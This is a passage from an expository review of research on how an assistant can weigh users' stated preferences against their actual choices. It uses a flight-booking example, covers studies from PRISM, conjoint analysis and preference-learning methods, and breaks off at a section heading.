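Participants in the lottery experiment could write whatever they liked. Many real assistants instead ask users for general priorities, such as accuracy or creativity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether people's stated priorities match how they rate actual responses. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. PRISM participants first stated how important seven attributes were to them, such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held several conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

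If stated priorities are accurate, people who put factuality first should reward factual answers more than other people do. Testing this requires measuring how factual an answer is, and the result depended on the measure. The table shows how many extra rating points an answer receives, on average, when both the person's priority and the measured attribute are one standard deviation higher.

| How the researchers measured each attribute | Extra rating points |
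|---|---|
| One feature of the text | 0.08 |
| A weighted combination of twelve text features | 0.42 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 |

The effect for single text features is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect for impressions is significantly larger. The effect for combined features is between the two and isn't clearly different from either. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with impressions of the wrong attribute, the average effect disappeared, so people weren't simply rewarding models that were good at everything.

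The near-zero result is probably due more to poor text features than to people's lack of self-knowledge. For factuality, the feature was the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words, which had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. But even the effect of 0.93 points is small, since the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

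A flight assistant faces the same problem if a user says comfort matters to them. The user may mean it and still care little about legroom in centimetres. It would be better for the assistant to apply the statement to other travellers' comfort ratings, or it could ask about legroom directly.

Participants' specific requests about answer length did track how they rated answers. The initial survey didn't ask about length, yet of the twelve text features, it had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points. In written feedback after each conversation, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers, and those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in their other conversations. The estimated effect implies that someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length a weight of about zero, but this is an extrapolation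 because hardly anyone did so. When the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, the effect was a little over half as large but still clear.

This result is less certain because the rules that searched the feedback for requests found only about a fifth of them, and because requests had no detectable relation to the length weight in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest link. Still, people's requests about length gave information about this weight that their ranking of the seven attributes did not.

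Participants also gave reasons for each choice, such as that the answer was helpful. Across the seven attributes, these reasons closely matched how well participants thought the answer did on the attribute they named (standardised association 0.55), but hardly matched the text feature for that attribute (0.03). If a user says "I chose this one because it was more comfortable", an assistant learns the user's impression but still has to find out what caused it.

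People differed in how much weight they gave to length in their ratings, but there was too little data to show which people gave it more. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Stated reasons were much more stable, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76, though people can be consistently wrong about their reasons.

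The lottery experiment, where two choices did as well as a person's written instructions, was a simpler case. Ellis and Huang's lotteries differed in a few known ways, and one number for risk described most people well. PRISM participants had about six conversations each, and the answers differed in twelve measured features and many unmeasured ones. An assistant can learn a lot from a few choices, but only if they test the weights it needs.

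### Tastes that are hard to put into words

In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the others with 75.8% accuracy, and one trained on 15 choices reached about 70%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers trained each model in stages and kept the version that did best on the test passages.

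The survey answers contained some information about the choices, but models that used them weren't reliably better than a model trained on one reader's choices alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the survey answers, because the models that used them also learned from many readers at once. The questions were also general, such as how important "skillful and rich language" is to the reader. As with PRISM, the weak result doesn't mean that a more specific statement, such as "I can't stand long descriptions of scenery", would be useless.

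People can probably put more of their preferences into words in some subjects than in others. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 317 million judgments of texts, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions. They trained one model on the texts and judgments, and another only on scores for criteria that can be written down. In programming, mathematics, law and journalism, the written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preferences that the researchers could predict. In fields such as creative writing and peer review, the criteria captured between 61% and 85%.

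This study looks at the tastes of groups and treats an individual's unusual tastes as noise. It still suggests that an assistant should trust what users say about flights, which have prices and departure times, more than what they say about novels.

### How well people know their own weights

For more than fifty years, psychologists have compared people's stated weights with weights fitted to their judgments. Chen and colleagues cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), Reilly and Doherty (1992), and Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) for the finding that the two agree only partly. They point out that agreement can be poor because people lack insight, judge inconsistently, or have different features in mind from the ones the researchers measured.

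Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with general theories about what should have mattered. These explanations are correct when the theory is correct. A traveller who says they took the cheaper flight because of its price is probably right, even if they inferred this as a stranger would. On this view, people's explanations are least reliable when the real cause is something less obvious, such as the flight's position at the top of the list.

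*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people know much more about how they make choices than studies from the 1970s and 1980s suggested. It argues that those studies wrongly assumed that everyone adds up weighted features. Many people take shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single feature. If researchers fit the wrong model to these people's choices, accurate reports of how they chose can look inaccurate.

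Morris and colleagues ran three experiments with about 240 people each. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine features per option, and then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including some that allowed for shortcuts. The full weighted sum was the best-fitting model for only 40% of people. The correlation between each person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films.

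About half the people who chose homes used only one feature, which is easy to report. When people who used only one feature are excluded, the averages are still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected an average of only 0.44 for homes.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people might be estimating their own weights by looking back at their choices, without any special access to their own minds. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their weights that is hard for others to see, although a statistical model would extract more from 100 choices than a human observer can.

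Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Participants made 14 choices between three imaginary high schools with seven features, such as graduation rate and average test score, and then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. In three experiments with about 200 people each, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.52, 0.54 and 0.48. Parents of high-school students did no better than other people. When participants instead rated each feature's importance from 1 to 9, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40. Percentages had the higher correlation in all three experiments, but the difference wasn't significant in any single one.

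Fourteen choices don't determine seven weights exactly, so even perfect self-knowledge would not give a correlation of 1. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights and got a correlation of about 0.79. But the simulated people never made mistakes, so the real ceiling is probably lower, and participants were probably somewhat closer to it than to 0.79.

The two studies also measured different things. Morris and colleagues compared the nine features within each person. Someone can do fairly well on this measure by knowing what nearly everybody wants, such as a good kitchen and little traffic. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one feature at a time, which shows whether people who say they care more about it than others really do. An assistant with a good population prior already knows what most people want, so the lower figures are closer to what it can expect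 to gain by asking.

Stated weights are more useful for making decisions than those figures suggest. Across all of Cash and Oppenheimer's experiments, stated and fitted weights led to different choices among three schools in only 16% to 21% of cases, because moderate errors in the weights often don't change which option ranks first.

In Morris and colleagues' study, the accuracy of people's self-knowledge ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the study measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people said they had into themselves, so an assistant can't identify users with good self-knowledge by asking how well they know themselves.

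### When choices mislead

These studies all treat fitted weights or actual choices as correct and score statements against them. This favours choices, because when someone accurately describes what they want but often fails to choose it, the description counts as wrong.

The lottery experiment may contain an example. Choices had the largest advantage among people who reversed their preferences when the same odds appeared in a different form. The match rate doesn't show whether people would stand by these reversals or regard them as mistakes. An agent that predicts the reversals serves people well in the first case, but repeats their mistakes with their money in the second. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for example because people give in to immediate temptations or say what sounds good.

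Defaults cause a similar problem. Suppose a booking page preselects flight A, the $300 JetBlue flight from the running example, and this user accepts the preselected flight half the time without comparing. The probability of ending up with A is then 0.5 plus half the logit probability of choosing A.

| Hypothesis | Weights (JetBlue, price) | Likelihood with the default | Posterior with the default | Posterior without a default |
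|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | (2, −1) | 0.866 | 0.262 | 0.280 |
| H2 | (2, 0) | 0.940 | 0.284 | 0.337 |
| H3 | (0, +1) | 0.866 | 0.262 | 0.280 |
| H4 | (0, −1) | 0.634 | 0.192 | 0.103 |

With the default, a booking raises the probability that the user likes JetBlue from 0.50 to only 0.55, compared with 0.62 without it. An assistant that ignored the default would infer too much from each booking, and after many bookings it would be confident of a preference the user may not have. Habit has much the same effect, because someone who rebooks last month's flight without looking has made only one decision across the two bookings.

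People may also have fewer options than the model assumes. Cash and Oppenheimer cite research showing that poorer families consider fewer schools because of practical constraints such as commuting time. A model that assumes such a family compared every school in the city will infer that they care little about school quality. An employee whose company pays only for JetBlue reveals nothing about their airline preferences by flying JetBlue.

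Even careful choices depend on how the options are presented. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, a 1990 review by Green and Srinivasan, describes experiments in which researchers added two intermediate prices to the three that people had been judging. The range of prices stayed the same, but price's estimated share of total importance rose by seven percentage points. One possible explanation is that people pay more attention to a feature that takes more values. If so, an assistant that shows flights at many different prices would conclude that its users care more about price than if it had shown only a few.

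People may also choose an option because of something that only looks like what they want. PRISM participants found longer answers more factual and informative, which may partly explain why they rated those answers higher. If some of the answers were long without being more factual, a system that learns from the ratings will produce long answers for people who asked for factual ones. In that case, the user's stated priority is a better guide to what they want than their choice.

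### How market researchers combined the two

Market researchers faced the same decision in conjoint analysis, a family of methods that estimate the value of a product's features from people's judgments of whole products. Green and Srinivasan report that in a typical commercial study of the early 1980s, each person judged 16 products described by eight features with three levels each. Estimating a separate value for every level requires 17 numbers, two per feature plus a constant, and 16 judgments are too few to determine them.

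Hybrid conjoint analysis, which Paul Green reviewed in 1984, fills this gap with self-reports. People first rate the importance of each feature and how much they like each level, from which the researchers calculate a self-reported utility. They then judge a small number of complete products. A simple version of the model is

U = a + b × U_self + corrections for individual features

Fitting b and the corrections to the product judgments shows how much to rely on the self-reports. If b is 1 and the corrections are zero, people described their preferences perfectly, while a b of zero means the self-reports added no information.

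Suppose a traveller reports weights of 2 on JetBlue and −1 on each hundred dollars, and their judgments of actual flights give b = 0.5 and a correction of −0.5 on price. The combined weights are then 0.5 × 2 = 1 on JetBlue and 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = −1 on each hundred dollars. This lowers the estimate of what they would pay extra for JetBlue from $200, based on the self-report alone, to $100.

Early hybrids often pooled the corrections across people, because no one judged enough products to support an individual estimate. Later versions adjusted more of the model to each person. *Individualized Hybrid Models for Conjoint Analysis* (1996) compares four of them in an industry study with 15 features, more than most people could be expected to trade off in a few judgments.

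Neither self-reports nor choices replaced the other as a source. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) describe methods then in use that ranged from choice-based models, which pooled everyone's choices and gave no weights for individuals, to CASEMAP, which relied entirely on self-reports. Individual hybrids and Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, in which a computer selects the questions as the interview proceeds, came in between. If either source had been clearly better for most purposes, the range would probably have been narrower by then.

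The hybrid methods' approach also suits an assistant. Self-reports can cover many features with little effort, and choices can correct the estimated importance of the few features that determine most purchases.

### Setting the balance

The correlations from research on self-knowledge can be converted into a number of choices. Suppose a weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's statements about it have a correlation of r with its true value. If both follow a normal distribution, the statement reduces the variance of the assistant's belief from 1 to 1 − r². Its precision (1/variance) therefore rises by

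1/(1 − r²) − 1 = r²/(1 − r²)

Under the logit model with β = 1, a choice between two options that differ by one unit of the feature adds p(1 − p) to the precision, where p is the probability of picking one of them. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the options are evenly matched. A statement therefore adds at least as much precision as 4r²/(1 − r²) such choices.

| Correlation of statements with true weights | Remaining standard deviation | Worth in choices |
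|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (schools, as measured) | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 0.66 (schools, corrected for the noise in 14 choices) | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 0.80 (homes) | 0.60 | 7.1 |

The correction divides 0.52 by the simulated ceiling of 0.79. The figure for homes is probably too generous, since that correlation partly reflects people knowing what everyone wants. Ellis and Huang found that two informative choices match a person's instructions, which is within the same range, although the instructions in their study covered a whole set of decisions rather than a single weight.

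Agentic-Priors gives every weight a standard deviation of 1 and left open whether a user's own figure should get a narrower prior than a language model's guess. The school experiments suggest a standard deviation of about 0.75 to 0.85 for a user's own figure, which is narrower but still wide enough for a few choices to change the estimate. The assistant should also move the figure part of the way towards the population average. At a correlation of 0.66, someone who states a weight one standard deviation above average probably has a true weight about two thirds of a standard deviation above it.

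A user's statements deserve more weight when their choices haven't tested the feature in question. If the user has only booked morning flights, for example, a single sentence about sleep may be enough to decide whether to book a red-eye. The same applies when a default, an employer or a lack of alternatives determined the choice. In these cases the assistant should give the choices less weight rather than assume the statement is more accurate than usual.

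Choices deserve more trust than statements when the user has made several real trade-offs between the features that matter, and when people struggle to describe the subject. Choices are also better for measuring how much each feature matters to the user. For example, two or three choices between a cheaper flight and a more convenient one will show how much a user means by "very important".

An assistant should treat a user's statement of a general priority as weak evidence about any measurable feature and follow it up with a concrete question, such as how much more the user would pay for a direct flight. It could rely on the answer at first, then give the user's bookings more weight than the answer after three or four informative choices. A booking from a list of company-approved flights would count as informative only if the list had offered a real alternative.

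## What to do when words and choices disagree

A user books a $300 JetBlue flight when a $200 Delta flight is on the same screen, and then says "I just want the cheapest". An assistant should consider why the booking and the statement disagree before deciding how to combine them, because the right remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread sentence | The user meant the cheapest JetBlue flight | Only one remark conflicts with the choices, and a rewording removes the conflict | Ask what the user meant |
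| Slip | The user clicked on the wrong row | The user cancels, or the conflict doesn't recur | Treat single choices as noisier |
| Constrained choice | An employer pays only for JetBlue | The conflict appears only on work trips | Remove the options the user couldn't take from the choice set |
| Missing feature | The Delta flight lands at a distant airport | The conflict recurs whenever that feature differs | Add the feature |
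| Change of situation or time | The user used to travel on company money | Old choices conflict with the sentence, but recent ones fit it | Give old choices less weight |
| Unmet goal | The user wants to save money but books JetBlue when tired | The conflict recurs, and the user regrets the choices | Ask which should govern future bookings |

Most of these causes look alike after a single booking. A missing feature and an unmet goal can be hard to tell apart even after ten bookings, since both produce choices that steadily contradict the user's words. The user's reaction to the pattern may distinguish them. Someone with a good reason will explain it ("Delta lands an hour from my house"), while someone who has fallen short of a goal will probably agree that the bookings were a mistake.

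When a user's words and choices conflict, either can be misleading about what they prefer. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Her words are misleading if she said this to impress her friends, but her choices are misleading if she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation.

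### Detecting a conflict

In the two-flight example, suppose the probability of a user saying "I just want the cheapest" is 0.3 under H1, 0.05 under H2, 0.02 under H3 and 0.8 under H4. These numbers are made up. The probability under H1 is fairly high because someone who likes JetBlue and minds paying might mean the cheapest JetBlue flight.

| Hypothesis | Weights (JetBlue, price) | After the click | Probability of the sentence | Posterior |
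|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | (2, −1) | 0.280 | 0.30 | 0.445 |
| H2 | (2, 0) | 0.337 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| H3 | (0, +1) | 0.280 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| H4 | (0, −1) | 0.103 | 0.80 | 0.436 |

The two remaining explanations are that the user likes JetBlue and overstated the importance of price (H1), and that the user cares only about price and clicked on the wrong flight (H4). The average weights are 1.07 on JetBlue and −0.85 on price, so an assistant that used them would book JetBlue again at the same fares, even though there's an almost 50% chance that the user doesn't care about the airline.

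We can detect disagreement by checking whether the user's choice makes their sentence more or less probable. The posterior doesn't show that anything is wrong, because it adds up to one however badly the evidence fits together. Before the click, the sentence has an average probability of 0.293 over the four hypotheses. After the click, the average is 0.189. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.65, and a ratio below one signals disagreement. The sentence changes the probability of the click by the same ratio.

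One low ratio is weak evidence of a problem. In the earlier example, "I do care what I pay" gives a ratio of 0.81 with the same click, but a person can reasonably care what they pay and still take the better airline. Over many users, though, the logarithm of the ratio should average zero or more if the prior and both likelihoods are correct. If the average is clearly negative, at least one of them is wrong.

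The assistant can separate H1 from H4 by offering JetBlue and Delta again with a $100 fare difference. The user would take JetBlue with probability 0.73 under H1 and 0.27 under H4. No other fare difference separates the two hypotheses as well. At equal fares, for example, those probabilities are 0.88 and 0.50. If the user takes JetBlue, the probability of H1 rises to 0.60 and that of H4 falls to 0.22. If they take Delta, the probability of H4 rises to 0.70 and that of H1 falls to 0.26.

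The new options should differ from the old ones. If the user avoided Delta because its flight went to a distant airport, they would avoid it again when given the same options, and the assistant would become more confident in H1 for the wrong reason. Offering a Delta flight to the same airport as the JetBlue flight would prevent this error.

### Weighting by confidence

QuickLAP lets the language model's confidence settle a conflict. Take the earlier correction, in which the user switched from the proposed Delta flight to JetBlue, but suppose that they now say "I just want the cheapest". The correction alone would raise the price weight from −1 to 0. If the language model proposes a shift of μ = −0.5, the update rule with ΔΦ = 1 and Λ = 1 gives

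δ = (0.1 − 0.5) / 1.1 = −0.36 when σ² = 0.1

δ = (10 − 0.5) / 11 = +0.86 when σ² = 10

The price weight ends up at −1.36 or −0.14, so the confidence score determines even the direction of the change. At σ² = 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.63, the words and the correction cancel out, so the weight stays at −1 and the estimate doesn't show that they conflicted.

The formula also makes the assistant more certain even when the sources disagree, because the precision of the updated belief, Λ + 1/σ², doesn't depend on how far apart the correction and the proposed shift are. If the language model marks only price as relevant, the JetBlue weight stays at 0, so the assistant can't conclude that the user minds paying but likes JetBlue.

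In the driving study by Abi Nader and colleagues, one participant said "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. The words limited the damage the steering correction would have done alone. Another participant said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model worked out the meaning because there was a cone on the road and no coin. The language model interpreted the words correctly in both cases, but the researchers did not test contradictory input systematically, and a confident misreading could do as much harm as a steering mistake.

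### When the assistant overestimates a source

If the assistant had assumed β = 5 instead of 1 in the two-flight example, the posterior after the click and the sentence would be 0.798 for H1 and 0.014 for H4. H1 would be 56 times as probable as H4, whereas at β = 1 the two are about equally probable. If the user were an H4 type who clicked carelessly, the assistant would be confident of a preference the user doesn't have, even though the user had told it the opposite.

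Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best one by an amount d, the likelihood of their true weights is at most exp(−βd), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Underestimating β is less harmful. If the person never makes mistakes, their true weights remain among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low β only makes the learner less sure of them.

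Many studies set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it for each kind, by having people act on a reward that the program already knew. They tested this with simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes or told a robot when to stop. When behaviour was very noisy, using the estimated β led to much better decisions than setting it to 1, and worked about as well as using the true value. It also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were systematically too optimistic, because no value of β describes that kind of error well.

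In one study, researchers gave seven people slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because it then learned to ask for comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues advise modellers to choose a low β when they can't estimate it well. Too low a value still has a drawback, because an assistant that underestimates how informative comparisons are may ask for demonstrations instead. The study didn't include language, but an overconfident likelihood has the same mathematical effect when the evidence is a sentence. If a speaker model gives "I just want the cheapest" a probability of nearly zero under H1, hearing that sentence would lead the assistant to all but rule out H1, even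 if the user meant the cheapest JetBlue flight.

### Separate noise levels and a test for shared weights

Transport researchers estimate how noisy each source is from the data. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, fitted one model to what travellers did and what they said they would do, and allowed for bias and random error in the statements. In its usual form, the method uses the same weights for both sources and adds two corrections for the stated choices:

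P(i is the actual choice) ∝ exp(w·x_i)

P(i is the stated choice) ∝ exp(γ(w·x_i + b_i))

Here γ measures how consistent stated choices are relative to actual ones. The term b_i is a bias that appears only in the survey, such as a tendency to say yes to any new train. The program fits w, γ and b to make all the data as probable as possible, so a noisy survey has less influence.

Combining the two sources makes sense only if both reflect the same weights. Swait and Louviere described a test for this in 1993. With K features and no bias terms, fitting each source separately takes 2K parameters, while fitting both together with one set of weights and γ takes K + 1. The joint model can't fit better than the separate ones. If twice the loss in log-likelihood is larger than chance would explain, by a chi-squared test with K − 1 degrees of freedom, the weights differ by more than a common factor.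 With two features, the usual threshold is 3.84.

For example, if bookings give weights of 2 on JetBlue and −1 on price, and survey answers give 1 and −0.5, a γ of 0.5 reconciles them. Both imply that the user would pay up to $200 extra for JetBlue, but the user answers surveys less consistently than they book. If the survey instead gives 0.5 and −2, no value of γ works, because the bookings imply that the user would pay up to $200 extra and the survey implies only $25.

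The test does not show which set of weights is right. It also needs far more choices than one user is likely to provide, so it is better suited to a company that wants to know whether its customers' survey answers match their bookings. Pooling many customers can make the distinction between noise and taste unreliable, however. Davis and colleagues cite a warning that a model may attribute real differences in preferences to noise.

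The joint method has been most useful where data on actual choices has gaps. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada used it in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* to predict how travellers would respond to changes in train service, and it accurately reproduced the observed totals. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) combined Californian households' actual car choices with their stated choices among petrol, electric, methanol and natural gas cars, most of which few people owned at the time.

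General remarks such as "comfort matters to me" are not choices, so they don't fit the second formula. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, treat such ratings as indicators of a hidden quality, which they then add to the choice model as a feature. The hidden quality need not match anything the researcher can measure directly, such as legroom.

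### Using statements without taking them at face value

Joint estimation still treats a stated choice as a distorted version of an actual one. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) assume only that the same hidden traits influence what people say and do. They use statements to sort people into types. For example, one job-seeker might report a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays, and another might report 90% only when the wage is high. Both may exaggerate, but their answers show that the second cares more about wages.

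To estimate how a circumstance x affects a decision, the method compares people who gave the same answers:

average decision under x = Σ_p P(answers p) × (average decision of people with x who gave answers p)

The sum is over all patterns of answers (or an integral if the answers are continuous). Within each group, people with and without x should be alike in the traits that matter, so the remaining difference between them is the effect of x. This requires that the answers reveal those traits and that each group contains people with x.

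The researchers applied this to retirement. In 2016, a US survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018, it recorded their actual health and whether they were working. Their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of not working by about 24 percentage points. The effect on what people did was smaller, and sorting them by their answers hardly changed it. If the method's assumptions hold, the gap comes mainly from people misjudging or misreporting what they would do.

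This version needs survey answers and decisions from the same people. When they come from different people, the data don't determine a single figure for the effect, so Méango and colleagues derive the narrowest range that the data allow.

A flight service could use the same idea to find out what "I just want the cheapest" means in practice, by counting how many of the users who say it still pay $100 more for JetBlue. The result would replace the made-up probabilities in the two-flight example with measured ones. But it would be an average across those users, so it couldn't show whether this user is an exception.

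### Keeping a broad posterior

Multiplying likelihoods works badly when the assistant is confident in two estimates and at least one is wrong. Suppose it concludes from a user's words that their price weight is −4 and from their choices that it is 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the two Gaussians gives a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The assistant is now more certain than it was of either estimate, but its new estimate is four of the original standard deviations away from both.

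Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when a user's words and choices disagree, the assistant should become less certain about what the user prefers. In one example, Alice chooses between four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. She says she wants the shortest, which suggests weights of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. Her past bookings suggest −9 on each dollar and −1 on each hour. If the assistant averaged these, it would put −5 on both and book the $2 flight without asking. But each of the four flights is best under some weights between the two estimates, so the assistant should treat all four as possible and ask Alice.

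Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds a suitable distribution from the behaviour that each estimate would produce:

1. Pick a random proportion, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a set of actions in which 30% come from an agent that follows the first estimate and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. Find the single set of weights that best explains all these actions.
4. Repeat with other proportions to get a distribution over weights.

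If both estimates lead to the same behaviour in some respect, every set of weights in the distribution leads to that behaviour too. Acting on any of these sets is also guaranteed to give the user at least as much true reward, on average, as acting on the worse of the two estimates.

A variant called MIRD-IF allows each estimate to be right about some features and wrong about others. It starts from every combination that takes each weight from one source or the other. If a user's words suggest weights of 0 on JetBlue and −1 on price, and their bookings suggest 2 and 0, one combination is 2 on JetBlue and −1 on price, which neither source suggested alone. This is H1, under which the user likes JetBlue and minds paying.

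The researchers compared the methods in a simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into dough and the dough into cake or toast, or use the flour for pasta. In one estimate the user strongly prefers cake, and in the other, toast. Both estimates also include a slight preference for pasta. With MIRD, the robot makes dough, which is useful for cake and toast. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, because both strong preferences might be wrong and pasta might be best. MIRD-IF's broader distribution is safer, but the robot gets less done. With both methods, the robot sometimes did nothing even when it should have made dough.

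The robot does this by penalising steps that would make it harder to satisfy a plausible preference later. A flight assistant could similarly reserve a fare that the user can cancel for free. The researchers tested their methods only in this small kitchen. MIRD would be slow in realistic settings because every sample requires a new round of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Asking the user

*GUIDE*, a system by Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, chooses questions for people who are selecting an investment portfolio. It represents its belief by 200 weighted guesses about the user's preferences. For each possible question, it calculates how much the answers would reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, averaged over the answers it expects:

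expected gain = current uncertainty − Σ_answers P(answer) × uncertainty after that answer

The system can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, or answer a question about a rule. A language model also turns free text into evidence about the same preferences, so everything the user says or chooses updates a single posterior.

GUIDE looks for contradictions. When a portfolio ranks highly but breaks a rule the user has stated, GUIDE can ask whether the rule is absolute and where the limit lies. An absolute rule excludes every option that breaks it, while a soft rule only makes those options less attractive. If the user's choices keep violating an absolute rule, GUIDE turns it into a soft one. For example, "I just want the cheapest" would exclude the $300 JetBlue flight if the rule were absolute. After the user booked JetBlue a few times, the assistant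 would treat the rule as a tendency and might ask how much more the user would pay for JetBlue.

This automatic downgrade is the right response if the user overstated the rule, but if they set the rule to stop themselves from overspending, the assistant would drop it when they need it.

The researchers tested GUIDE on five types of simulated investor, using 75 portfolios and 50 runs for each type. The table shows the average regret, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio was than the best one for that investor.

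| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN (earlier system) | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL (earlier system) | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, choices between two portfolios only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Most of GUIDE's advantage came from features that both versions shared: starting with information from a survey of investors and spending the first few turns finding out which goals mattered. Adding other question types helped very little at first and did harm later. Tiwari and colleagues think the late questions disturbed an estimate that was already good, which would be a reason to stop asking questions early.

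The simulated investors' words and choices came from the same hidden weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well GUIDE handles a real conflict. People may find it tiresome or embarrassing to have a program point out their contradictions. An assistant could ask about a contradiction only when the remaining hypotheses lead to different bookings and a mistake would be expensive.

### What language models do when they get both

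When an assistant puts both a user's statements and choices in a prompt, the language model has to resolve any conflict between them. In their lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang gave some agents a person's written instructions, some that person's 13 choices, and some both. On new lotteries, the agent with only the instructions and the agent with only the choices made different predictions in 25% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% with GPT-5.4. In those cases, the agent with both sources made the same prediction as the instructions-only agent 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT-5.4.

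Two products built on the same user data could therefore make different decisions for the same person, without anyone having chosen a rule for conflicts. Ellis and Huang say the difference is consistent with how the companies train their models. They describe Anthropic's method as explicitly prioritizing a user's stated goals, and OpenAI's training on human ratings as not doing so. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't vary the training and the two models differ in many other ways.

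Claude's preference for instructions probably didn't help its users in this experiment. Each question had only two options, so whenever the two single-source agents disagreed, exactly one was right. With Claude, the agent that saw only choices was 3 percentage points more accurate overall. The two agents disagreed in a quarter of cases, and the whole difference must come from those, so the choices were right in about 56% of them and the instructions in 44%. If Claude was no better than chance at telling which to follow, following the instructions two thirds of the time would make it right in 48% of these cases.

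This calculation again treats the person's later choices as correct. A developer should decide whether the assistant is meant to match a user's choices or follow their instructions, and test how the model handles conflicts between the two, because the default can change with the next version.

### Which source should have authority

Economists have traditionally judged what is good for a person by what that person chooses. Choices have consequences for the person who makes them, whereas people can say they prefer healthy food or cheap flights without giving anything up. Méango and colleagues write that, until recently, most economists saw the gap between statements and actions as a reason not to use statements at all. Respect for the user is another argument for following choices. An assistant that overrules a user's bookings because of something they once said may be imposing a standard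 the user no longer accepts.

Others think considered statements can be a better guide. In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian distinguish the preferences that best explain people's choices from those that represent their actual interests. They argue that the two are more likely to differ when people accept a default, face a complex decision or have little experience of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan make a related argument about online platforms. In their model, users' impulsive side keeps them scrolling when their reflective side would stop, so a platform that treats time spent as a sign of value can make its users worse off.

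A third view is that neither words nor choices automatically settle what a person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that revealed preference is often a good approximation, but point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean someone wanted to fail. They are just as sceptical of people's judgments about themselves, since people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

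The third view seems the most plausible for an assistant, because words and choices conflict for different reasons. An employer or a default may have made the choice, or the assistant may have misread a remark, so always favouring one over the other would sometimes be wrong. When the user hasn't met a goal they stated, more evidence about what they said and did may not show which to follow, so the user has to decide, preferably when they are not about to book. The assistant could ask, "You've said you want to save money, but you usually pay more for JetBlue. Which should I go by?"

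### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

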